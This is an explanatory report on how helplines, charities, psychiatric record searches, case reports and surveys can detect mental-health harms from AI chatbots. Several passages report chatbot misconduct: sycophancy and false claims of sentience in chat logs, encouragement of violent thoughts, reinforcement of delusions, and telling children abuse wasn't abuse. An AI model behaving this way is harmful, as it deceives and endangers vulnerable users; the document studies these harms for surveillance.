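The network could use its meetings to check whether matching reports are a coincidence. After a helpline raises something new, the organiser could ask every helpline at the next meeting whether it has since had a similar contact. For AI, the closest example in the notes is the Commission's request in April for cases involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

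Suppose 19 helplines answered the same question at two meetings, and the number answering yes rose from two to nine. If nothing had really changed, a difference that large, in either direction, would turn up by chance only about 3% of the time. Publicity could still explain the rise, so someone would have to look into the nine cases. But the network would have a figure it could track every six weeks without changing the quarterly form.

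## National helplines and charities

Some national charities have published figures for cases that involve AI, which Insafe's quarterly form can't supply. In July 2026 the British mental health charity Mind announced that nearly 10% of the safeguarding concerns it had received since January were about harm linked to AI, and that it had received no such concerns before 2026. A safeguarding concern is a report that someone may be at risk of abuse or other serious harm, so these are probably among the most serious cases Mind deals with. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of concerns.

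### Ten per cent of an unknown total

Ten per cent could mean 3 concerns out of 30 or 30 out of 300.

| AI-related concerns | All concerns | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 30 | 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |

With 3 out of 30 cases, the underlying share could plausibly range from about one in 30 to one in four, and one more case would add three percentage points. Mind could be fairly sure that AI plays a part in a substantial minority of its most serious cases if the count were 30 out of 300.

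Even three cases would be some evidence of a change. Suppose three such concerns reached Mind between January 2025 and June 2026, and each was equally likely to arrive in any month. The chance that all three came in the last six months is (1/3)³, or about 4%. Mind may have published the figure because it stood out, which would make three cases weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, but thirty cases after none would still be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

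More harm may still not explain the whole increase. ChatGPT had been available for three years by the end of 2025, and newspapers were writing about deluded users that summer. If Mind handles hundreds of concerns a year and harm had grown gradually, a few concerns involving AI should have turned up in 2025. The jump from zero suggests that staff also became more likely to notice AI's role or write it down. Mind could check by searching its older notes for words such as "chatbot", much as England's hepatitis team reconstructed four years of normal counts.

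### When Childline first heard about fake nudes

Childline, a British helpline for children, received its first contacts about AI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, according to the NSPCC, the children's charity that runs it. NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* gives the example of a 14-year-old boy who had sent a girl a picture of his friend's face on an AI-made body. She put the face on a naked body and demanded £50.

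That example is undated, and the NSPCC doesn't say what the 2019 contacts were about, so they may have had nothing to do with fake nudes. The evidence from the winter of 2023–24 is firmer. In November 2023 the UK Safer Internet Centre, Britain's member of Insafe, warned that pupils were using AI to make indecent images of other children, according to *Helplines*, a list of the centre's announcements. Two months later, the NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* reported that most mentions of AI at Childline involved fake sexual images or threats to make them. The charity withheld the number of mentions because it was low and publishing it might have made children doubt that their conversations were confidential.

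| Date | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Childline starts to receive contacts about AI |
| November 2023 | UK Safer Internet Centre warns about pupils making fake sexual images |
| January 2024 | NSPCC reports that fake sexual images dominate Childline's AI contacts |
| June 2025 | A new law makes it a crime to create fake intimate images of adults without consent |
| February 2026 | That offence comes into force |
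| June 2026 | Government gives companies three months to block nude images on children's devices |
| September 2026 | The deadline passes, and the NSPCC calls for legislation |

Fake sexual images of children were already illegal, so the 2025 law filled a gap for images of adults. It took effect 25 months after the NSPCC's announcement and eight months after it was passed. By then, no better warning system was needed to identify the problem. Campaigners, survivors and several charities had pressed for the law, so it can't be credited to helpline data alone.

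### What Childline's keyword searches count

The NSPCC later began to release numbers. Childline recorded 178 counselling sessions that mentioned AI-related phrases in a year, according to *Criminals using AI images to extort children, new NSPCC chief says* (Bancroft, 2025). *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reports 367 between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024, which is too large a rise to be explained by chance.

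Sessions that mentioned AI were still fewer than one in 200 of all Childline sessions. NSPCC's *More than half of all Childline counselling sessions support children* reports 82,882 mental health sessions in 2024–25, or 52% of the total, which implies about 80,000 sessions of all kinds in six months.

Of the 367 sessions, 191 (also 52%) were about wellbeing, including suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The two categories may not match exactly, but a proportional reporting ratio for AI and mental health would be around 1. Chatbots could still be harming some of these children, since such ratios work badly for common problems.

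The details are more useful for early warning. Some children had used AI to "diagnose" an eating disorder or plan a long fast. In other cases, a chatbot discouraged a child from telling a safe adult about abuse, or told the child that what happened wasn't abuse. Complaints this specific should be rare enough for a few extra cases to stand out.

According to NSPCC's *The government must be tougher on social media platforms*, Childline's figures for social media come from keyword searches of counsellors' free-text notes and include neutral and even positive mentions. The AI figures appear to come from a similar search. If so, the 367 could include simple chatbot referrals. But two people could check 367 notes against a case definition in a week. The NSPCC could also run the same search on notes back to 2019, which would give it a baseline that Insafe's categories can't provide.

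Which platform ranks first depends on which Childline sessions are counted. In the year to March 2026, TikTok came up most often in Childline's notes. But Snapchat came up most often in sessions about online sexual abuse, according to NSPCC's *Top 5 platforms and apps linked to online child sexual abuse* (2026).

| Platform | All mentions | Sessions about online sexual abuse | Second figure as a share of the first |
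|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,781 | 234 | 13% |
| Snapchat | 1,106 | 324 | 29% |
| Instagram | 569 | 197 | 35% |

Instagram has the highest share, although it came up least often of the three. No chatbot appears in the top five on either list. But at their April to September pace, AI terms would have reached about 730 mentions over the year, more than Instagram.

Childline held 2,444 sessions about online sexual abuse that year, 36% more than the year before, according to NSPCC's *Childline counselling sessions*. Almost two thirds of the sessions mentioned none of the five leading platforms. The total doesn't separate fake pictures from real ones, so it can't show how much of the increase, if any, is due to AI.

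Charities often publish opinion polls beside figures like these. The NSPCC's page on the 2019 contacts leads with a survey of 3,356 people, most of whom worried that AI might be unsafe for children. Mind's announcement includes a poll in which 60% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health said they had used it instead of formal support. *NSPCC Midlands reports rising number of AI related concerns* (Wall, 2026) mentions a rise in contacts without giving a number, alongside a survey finding that three in five young people fear AI-made pictures of themselves. Polls like these measure worry or use rather than harm. A person can worry about fake nudes without becoming a victim, and many of the 60% in Mind's poll may have found the chatbot helpful.

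### Services that deal with the pictures

SWGfL, an online safety charity, set up the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2015, after sharing intimate images without consent became a crime. It did so partly because a helpline for professionals had been getting more calls about the problem. The Revenge Porn Helpline helps adults get images taken down.

The Revenge Porn Helpline received 63 reports of people sharing fake sexual images in 2025, up from 58 in 2024, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Chance could easily explain a difference of five. Fake images accounted for 1.4% of the 4,390 reports made by phone or email, about the same share as the year before. They accounted for 0.25% of the helpline's headline total of 24,786 reports, which includes 20,396 sessions with a chatbot that guides visitors around the helpline's website.

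Mortimer doesn't believe the problem is that small or that stable. In the Forensic Focus interview *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*, she said that most victims probably don't know the pictures exist. This is plausible, because people often make fakes to impress their peers rather than to threaten the victim. People who are secretly filmed often don't know it either, yet reports of voyeurism to the helpline more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Those victims often rang because someone had shared a picture, and only then mentioned that they hadn't known it was taken. The helpline may likewise hear about fake images only once they spread.

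The Internet Watch Foundation finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed, without needing victims to come forward. It found 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026). About 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 46% of other videos. The count depends partly on where its analysts look, and one offender can produce hundreds of videos, so it doesn't show how many victims there are. But extra searching could hardly account for a 265-fold rise. In the same year, the Revenge Porn Helpline's count rose by 9%. The two services cover different victims and material, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on calls alone to detect this kind of abuse.

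### Services that mention AI without counting it

Other helplines have reported concerns about AI but have not published a count of AI-related contacts. Australia's Kids Helpline reported "rising concerns" about AI tools in February 2026. The figures in yourtown's *Online concerns among young people rise as digital life grows more complex* (2026) cover all online worries, which rose from around 5% to 6.7% of counselling contacts with 12- to 15-year-olds. Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect during the three months these figures cover, and many callers were worried about it.

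In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline recorded 1,132 cases of online abuse by men in 2025. It blamed fake profiles and AI-generated content for a rise in anonymous abuse, but iKNOW Politics' summary has no separate figure for AI. Samaritans bases its concerns about chatbots on published research and a panel of people with personal experience, rather than a count of calls.

Published counts from fraud lines and domestic abuse charities are hard to find. Domestic abuse services probably hear about fake images, since 53% of the women who told the Revenge Porn Helpline who was responsible named a current or former partner. A worker helping a woman leave such a partner may reasonably record the violence but not the app used to make the images.

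### The Human Line Project

People harmed by chatbots have also started to collect cases themselves. The best-known group, the Human Line Project, began in March 2025, the same month OpenAI's executives received their wave of odd emails. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old Canadian who had run a house-painting business, founded it after one of his relatives went into hospital convinced that ChatGPT was sentient.

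Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who posted them to fill in a Google form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and got around 10 replies, reporting six deaths or hospital admissions, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). This ratio can't be used to estimate the risk to chatbot users, because he had looked for people with alarming stories. But the search was a quick way to discover a harm, and it cost almost nothing.

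Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter and another early member, had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them, and nobody replied. Those agencies therefore had evidence of a chatbot-related delusion, but presumably dismissed his warnings as crank messages.

Brooks later told his story to the *New York Times*. A man in New York State, who still thought he was rescuing a sentient chatbot, read the article, recognised himself in it and joined the group. On a graph of membership he would look like a case of stimulated reporting, but his delusion predated the article, which helped him recognise it.

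Michigan Public reported that the group had around 200 members, while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reported about 400. Relatives and friends can join too, so neither figure is a count of cases. The group started vetting people after trolls disrupted its early meetings. The vetting keeps out impostors, but it isn't a medical assessment. The project also works with lawyers who are suing OpenAI, and Brooks, its first employee, is one of the plaintiffs.

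Researchers have checked some of the Human Line Project's cases more thoroughly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some uploaded their logs through a survey, and others gave them to the project, which removed identifying details before passing them on. The researchers read the transcripts and left out any that showed no sign of delusion. Journalists had already confirmed the real-life events described in some participants' logs.

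The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand, so the researchers had an AI model look for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's coding matched the researchers' almost as well as theirs matched one another's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

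The chat logs are much better evidence of what a chatbot did than a counsellor's note, and few helplines could obtain them. But the study had no comparison group of untroubled users, so it can't show whether sycophancy is more common in conversations that go wrong. The 19 volunteers, some of them already famous from news stories, also can't represent everyone who has had such an experience. Their logs would be most useful for writing a case definition that other services could apply to their own callers.

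### How British charities compare notes

Besides the working group on suicide methods, Samaritans shares information about online harm through two other groups. One is the Early Warning Working Group at the UK Safer Internet Centre. The APPG on Child Criminal Exploitation and Knife Crime (2022), a group of British parliamentarians, describes the centre as a partnership between Childnet International, the Internet Watch Foundation and SWGfL. The working group's discussions can therefore draw on people who hear from schools, people who help adult victims and people who look for abuse images.

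The other group focuses on vulnerable users. According to Internet Matters' *UKCIS Vulnerable Users Working Group*, its members are volunteers from charities and other organisations, and the British, Scottish and Welsh governments support its work. That government support gives the group a direct way to reach officials.

Insafe publishes notes of its meetings, but little is public about what the Early Warning Working Group discusses. The centre's November 2023 warning about pupils is the kind of result one would hope for, but it came from schools' reports, and the group may have had no part in it. Outsiders can't tell how often the group has caught harms early or missed them.

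Its members would also struggle to combine their figures, because Childline counts sessions that mention a word, Mind counts safeguarding concerns, the Revenge Porn Helpline counts reports and the Internet Watch Foundation counts videos. One fake video of a schoolgirl could be counted by both Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation, and if she rang Childline three times it could be counted four times. A combined total would be meaningless, but the group could still check whether each member's count had risen since the last meeting.

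That depends on each charity noticing and passing on what it hears, which can fail even in urgent cases. In 2026, the NSPCC discovered that it had not passed some high-risk contacts from children to local councils (Eichler, 2026, *NSPCC admits failing to report high-risk child contacts to councils*). Child Helpline International recommends that every child helpline appoint one person to handle AI-related queries and set clear routes for reporting harmful chatbot replies to the company, the police or a specialist service. That person would see cases that are now scattered among dozens of counsellors, and would be the obvious person to send to the working group.

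## Clinicians' records and case reports

Psychiatric services write notes on every patient they see, and researchers can search those notes for mentions of chatbots, much as the NSPCC appears to search Childline's notes.

### Ten million notes from Denmark

The first search of this kind came from Aarhus University in Denmark. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of a psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people. The records included more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people most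 often misspell its name.

The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, discussed their disagreements, and judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these patients had worsening delusions. Six had stronger suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves, and five had used one to fixate on calories, which made their eating disorders worse. A few became more manic, and some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept turning to a chatbot to relieve intrusive thoughts.

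"Compatible with harm" is a much weaker judgement than "probable" on the scales that drug safety assessors use. The readers couldn't tell whether these patients would have got worse anyway. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, whether to learn about their symptoms, as informal therapy or for company, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks.

The study had a waiver of consent, so the researchers could read the notes without contacting the patients. That probably improved the results, because patients with delusions about a chatbot may well refuse to join a study of chatbots. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers withheld exact numbers for very small groups, which is probably why there is no published count of the mania cases. The rule is sensible, but it can obscure the first two or three cases of a new harm, which matter most for early warning.

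The same team had earlier searched psychiatric notes for symptoms linked to COVID-19 and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Researchers can therefore apply the method to a new topic quite quickly, provided staff name it in their notes. The pandemic was easier to study in one respect, because everyone was living through it, whereas only some patients use chatbots and the Danish staff don't routinely ask whether they do.

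Notes about harmful chatbot use became clearly more frequent over the period, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, though Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff. He had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, and the two people who read the notes were his co-authors, so it was worth having an outside group repeat the study.

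### Why 38 in 54,000 isn't a rate

An incidence rate is the number of new cases among people at risk over a known period. Neither the 38 nor the 54,000 fits that definition, so dividing the first by the second, which gives about 7 in 10,000, does not give the risk that a chatbot will harm a psychiatric patient.

The 38 are patients who happened to mention a chatbot and whose clinician recorded it using one of the 22 spellings. A note about a man's "AI girlfriend" would not have matched. The 54,000 include people who never used a chatbot and people whose last contact with the service was in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Patients' time in treatment ranged from a single visit to years.

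Clinical notes may leave out much of patients' chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a university hospital in Essen, Germany, where over six months staff asked every new psychotherapy outpatient whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) had. The Danish notes mention chatbot use of any kind for about one patient in 430.

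The two groups aren't alike, since the German patients were seeking psychotherapy and answered between October 2025 and March 2026, when far more people used chatbots than in 2022. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for their mental health, a tenth of the German share, that would be about 1,600 people, and the notes recorded such use for at most 126.

Psychiatrists have much more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient to trust his voices than that one helped him plan his shopping. It would therefore also be wrong to divide the 38 by the 126 and conclude that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

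The German clinic avoided most of these problems by asking everybody, although 236 of its 1,048 patients left the question blank. Of the chatbot users who answered a further question, 61% had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and two thirds of those had found it unhelpful. These answers don't show how many were harmed, because the clinic's set questions did not cover whether the chatbot had made anything worse. One more question would have given the clinic both the number and the proportion of patients who felt harmed.

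### A second search, in Tennessee

Bergson and colleagues ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, also with a waiver of consent. It covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so they would have missed someone whose chatbot use had worsened only an eating disorder.

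One team found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 1.3 in every 10,000. The other found 11 Danish patients with worse delusions, or 2.0 in 10,000, and chance could explain the difference. It's reassuring that the two teams got similar figures while working in different languages, but both figures depend heavily on how often clinicians record chatbot use in their notes.

Bergson and colleagues treat their figure as an estimate of prevalence and write that it converges with one from OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week. That seems to overstate the agreement, because OpenAI's figure is five times as high and covers a week of ChatGPT users, while the hospital's covers 40 months of psychiatric patients.

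In 17 of the 28 cases, staff made the relevant note when the patient first came to them with psychosis. The same was true for only 8 of the 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no recorded chatbot use, and for 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

That may be right, but clinicians also take their fullest history at a first episode, when they are looking for a cause and the family is present. And 25 of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medication, so most were not new to psychiatry.

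Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophantic update, in May 2024. The period after the release makes up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The excess could mean that GPT-4o was worse than earlier models, but it fits equally well with more people using chatbots and more psychiatrists having heard of the problem. Also, the notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases.

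The numbers are also small enough for individual judgements to affect the results. The raters agreed on about 86% of their classifications, which suggests that a tie-breaker decided the category for roughly ten of the 73 patients.

### What one patient can show

Searching clinical records can produce a count of cases, but the notes seldom include what the chatbot wrote. Pierre and colleagues, by contrast, had the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother. She had worked with large language models as a student and as a medical professional, so ignorance of the technology can't explain what happened to her.

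In the logs, ChatGPT wrote that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. She urged it to use "magical realism energy". It gave her a long list of traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". When she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy, and a few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

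A helpline's form would record this case as one delusion with the chatbot as conversation partner. The logs also show that the chatbot gave the right warning, and that the warning didn't work because encouragement came in the same conversation. A company could learn from that detail, which tick-box forms would miss, and check its other conversations for the same pattern.

A chat log can also establish the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of confusion and total insomnia. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested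 she had supernatural powers.

So the conversations came well before the week of illness. But the girl also had cold symptoms, a racing heart and a slight fever, and her doctors investigated her physical health extensively. A reader of the case report can weigh those facts against the messages, whereas a table of psychosis cases with AI involvement would list her as a single entry and leave out the fever.

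The man in Seattle with bromide poisoning was the only earlier case that Pierre and colleagues knew of in the psychiatric literature when they wrote up their patient. The cause of the Seattle man's delusions is much better established than in the other cases, because doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis, and a blood test can detect bromide. The evidence that a chatbot led him to take it is weaker without a record of the conversation. Anyone can still ask a chatbot similar questions and see whether it suggests bromide, though a newer version may answer differently.

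A single case can therefore show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happened, and give other clinicians something specific to ask about. It can't show how often that harm happens, or what would have happened to the same woman, just as short of sleep and on the same stimulant, if she had spent that night reading her brother's old emails.

The number of published cases is a poor guide to how common the harm is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of clinical reports up to March 2026, drew on 35 sources of various kinds. Doctors have to find the time to write a case up, and in many places they need the patient's permission. Journals also want new kinds of cases, so they are less likely to publish the tenth patient with the same delusion than the first, even though surveillance relies on repeated cases to show a pattern.

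### Asking the clinicians

Most clinicians never publish their cases, but they will often describe them if asked. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people with psychosis that year after they spent excessive time talking to AI. Most told him about it themselves and showed him the chats on their phones, and one brought a printout. He learned about the other cases' chatbot use from relatives, so a psychiatrist who never spoke to the family would have counted fewer.

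In January 2026 the *New York Times* reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Their accounts included some benefits, such as practising social skills, but were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people charged with violent felonies whom she had assessed the previous year. Her figure is valuable because few clinicians said how many people they had seen in total, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 21%.

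A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Bergson and colleagues searched the whole medical centre's records and found about 12 such cases a year after May 2024. One psychologist is unlikely to have seen more than half of the centre's cases unless she specialises in delusions, so the records may miss many. She may also have used a looser definition.

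The newspaper's respondents aren't a representative sample of clinicians, since people with a story are more likely to talk to a reporter. Adding their cases to the published ones would also count some patients twice. One account describes a health professional on ADHD medication who became convinced that her dead brother was communicating with her through a chatbot, and she is almost certainly the UCSF patient.

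Random sampling should give a fairer picture, as long as people reply. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed American psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 (about 6%) took part. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that, among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on the chatbots and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, while 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

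The 15% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be tiny. If 100 psychologists had 50 patients each, and 15 of the psychologists had each seen one such patient, that would be 15% of the psychologists but 0.3% of the patients. The wording is also loose, because psychologists use "distorted thinking" for everyday habits such as assuming the worst, which are much milder than delusions. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* shortened the finding to "delusional thinking", which makes it sound considerably worse.

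A smaller survey has a similar problem with its wording. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes the 31 as having encountered a patient using AI for mental health, either directly or through a close colleague. A third would be a striking share under the first description but a surprisingly low one under the second.

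More than 2,000 psychiatrists replied to the survey reported in the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026). The highlights cover their own use of AI, their training and their views on regulation, but include no figure for patients harmed. This is unfortunate, because few other surveys have reached so many of the people likely to see the worst cases.

Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, emailed members of South Korea's national psychiatric association and asked them to describe any memorable event involving generative AI in their practice. Of the 408 psychiatrists and trainees who took the survey, 311 gave a usable answer to at least one open-ended question. The researchers treated the events as early signs of benefit or harm that might appear in ordinary care long before any formal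 study.

The answers included high-risk situations, AI as something patients form a relationship with, and patients who set a chatbot's interpretation against their psychiatrist's. A search for delusions or suicidal thoughts can easily miss the last of these, but it could lead people to stop treatment, as the man who refused his antipsychotic did. An open question is a good way to find harms that have no category yet, but only repeating it can show whether they are increasing.

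Each way of learning from clinicians makes up for some of what the others miss.

| Method | Who gets counted | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records, as Olsen and colleagues and Bergson and colleagues did | Patients whose notes mention a chatbot | Tracks change within one service | Misses patients nobody asked |
| Writing up a case, as Pierre and colleagues and Aquilina did | One patient whom doctors chose | Shows the order of events and the chatbot's words | Gives no idea of frequency |
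| Questioning clinicians, as the American Psychological Association and Kim and colleagues did | Clinicians who reply | Gathers kinds of harm from many services | Counts clinicians, or stories, rather than patients |
| Asking every new patient, as Diel and colleagues did | Patients who answer | Supplies a denominator | Relies on patients to recognise harm |

### Where a clinician could send a case

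A doctor who sees such a patient has no well-known clinical register to report to. Since 2023, many chatbot users and, especially, their relatives have written to Østergaard, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He wants clinicians to start by publishing case reports with their patients' consent. These would build up detailed evidence, but slowly. The messages he receives can't replace a register with a case definition and someone to check for duplicates.

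Health services could detect some harms by searching clinicians' existing notes, without asking them to report anything. The Danish search produced 181 notes in 34 months, or about five a month, which one person could read in a morning. Repeating the search every month would turn a one-off study into surveillance. Bergson and colleagues took their notes from a database belonging to Epic, a record system widely used in American hospitals, so other hospitals could copy their search fairly easily.

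A change would still take a long time to detect in one region's records. The 38 Danish cases average about one a month. Under the Poisson model, four or more cases would occur by chance in 1.9% of months, so four is a reasonable alarm threshold. If the true rate doubled to two a month, the alarm would take seven months, on average, to go off. Ten such regions together would average ten cases a month. With a threshold of 18, which they would reach by chance in 1.4% of months, a doubling would have about a 70% chance of setting off the alarm in the first month.

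The search terms would need regular updates as new products appeared, and staff would have to ask about chatbots consistently. A monthly count would also leave it uncertain whether chatbots had caused the patients' problems. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, told López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic.

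UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. It could help show whether long nights with a chatbot begin before or after the first symptoms. If they usually begin after, they are more likely a sign of illness than its cause, though they could still make it worse. Sarma also hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents.

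## Surveys, company figures and incident databases as checks

Population surveys reach satisfied chatbot users as well as those in trouble, so they can supply the denominator that frontline records lack. AI companies can count every user of their own products, and incident databases include some cases that never reached a helpline or a clinic.

### A ninefold disagreement

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, at English schools and colleges. In spring 2025, 662 of them (2.7%) said they had used an AI system such as ChatGPT for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, a charity's survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, found that 25% had done so.

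Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Okechukwu and colleagues asked students where they had found mental health support, and listed AI alongside websites and specialist services. Many other surveys ask people what they use AI for, and offer mental health as one of the answers. A girl who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might mention it when asked how she used AI, but not when asked where she had found mental health support.

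*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 27% of students in the 2023 round of the school survey had received mental health support from any source, and most of these had turned to friends and family. If that share was similar in 2025, about one in ten of the students who got support got some of it from AI. The charity's 25% is almost as large as the share who got support from any source, so it probably includes many conversations that the students in the school survey wouldn't have called support.

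University surveys also find high figures. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that a quarter of 2,020 students had used AI for their mental health in the previous six months.

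How pollsters find people also matters. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that published estimates of this use ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. Polls that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while those that didn't, or didn't report doing so, averaged 35.8%. The paper cites research suggesting that bots may write 30 to 50% of the answers in some online surveys.

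The choice of denominator can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 teenagers came to harm after asking a chatbot for support. The risk to each user would be 3.7% if 2.7% of teenagers used chatbots this way, but 0.4% if 25% did. A helpline that counts every child who got bad advice from a chatbot while upset needs the broader usage figure of 25%, because its case definition is also broad.

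Repeated surveys can also show whether a rise in contacts simply reflects wider use. McBain and colleagues' November figure was up by almost half from the 13.1% in a similar survey, which Okechukwu and colleagues date to February and March 2025. If an American youth helpline's chatbot-related contacts had grown by half over the same months, wider use could explain the increase without any change in the risk to each user.

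Frontline services may already be in touch with many of these young people. In the English schools, 92% of those who had used AI for support had also found help elsewhere, and 46% had used formal health or social care services. But 63% of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody about it, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The two groups differ in country and age, but services probably won't hear about chatbot use unless they ask. Asking would still miss the 52 English students who had used AI and no other source of support.

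### How many say a chatbot harmed them

Okechukwu and colleagues asked whether the support had helped, but not whether it had done harm. Of the 580 students who answered, 56% called it helpful and 13% unhelpful, which may mean only that it was useless rather than harmful. Among the young Americans, 92% called the advice helpful, but their survey offered no neutral answer and two thirds chose "somewhat helpful". Ratings like these can also miss serious harm, because a man whose chatbot supports his delusion that he is on a secret mission may rate it as very helpful.

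One charity, Mental Health UK, asked about harm in a poll of 2,000 adults in October and November 2025, reported in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. It found that 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of these users had found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, 11% had received harmful information about suicide, 11% felt more anxious or depressed, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

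The psychosis figure is hard to believe. Eleven per cent of 37% is about 4% of adults, or more than two million people in the UK. If chatbots had caused or worsened psychosis in that many people, psychiatrists would hardly need to search their notes for "ChatGPT" and its misspellings to find cases. Respondents also reported psychosis as often as feeling more anxious or depressed, which is strange because anxiety and depression are much more common complaints.

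Careless answers could produce this pattern. If 10% of answers came from bots or people clicking at random, and they ticked each harm half the time, every harm would score at least 5% even if none had happened. If 22% of answers were like this, they would account for the whole 11%. Nobody has shown that this poll had such a problem, and some people may have understood "delusions" loosely. The poll is reasonable evidence that some users feel a chatbot harmed them, but not that two million had psychotic symptoms because of one.

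In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) used a standard screening questionnaire instead of asking people to diagnose themselves. In July 2025 they surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these, 28% scored as being at elevated risk of psychosis, but only a clinician could determine how many really were.

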